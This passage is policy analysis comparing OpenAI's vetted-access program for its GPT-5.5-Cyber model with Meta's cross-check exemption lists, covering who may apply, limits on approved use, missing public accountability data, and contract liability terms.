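The admission process is more open than the one for cross-check's list-based review. Individuals and organizations can apply to OpenAI, while Meta chose the accounts itself and rejected the Oversight Board's proposal to let users apply. A business could qualify for Meta's lists by spending enough, whereas buying a contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI considers applicants' identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. But these factors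 are broad, and an independent researcher without a well-known employer may find it hard to show a wider benefit.

OpenAI also limits what approval covers. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. Organizations are supposed to keep a separate workspace for internal security work. Other safeguards still apply, and users who think one has wrongly blocked a defensive request can send the details to OpenAI's support staff. These limits make an exemption less likely to spread beyond its purpose the way Meta's technical corrections did.

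The program is weaker on public accountability. The Board wanted Meta to publish its criteria for listing accounts and audit the lists every year. OpenAI's help page gives general criteria but not the number of approved users, the share of applications accepted or the users' countries. Detailed criteria could help an attacker write a convincing application, but this information would help little.

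The same page lists prohibited uses but gives no expiry date for access, schedule for rechecking users or procedure for removing them. In a contract addendum, OpenAI requires customers to pay for third-party claims if someone uses their access in violation of its terms, and removes the usual limits on their liability. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this condition are exempt. This liability gives companies a reason to guard their logins, but if someone steals one, OpenAI still has to notice and cut off access before the thief uses it in an attack.
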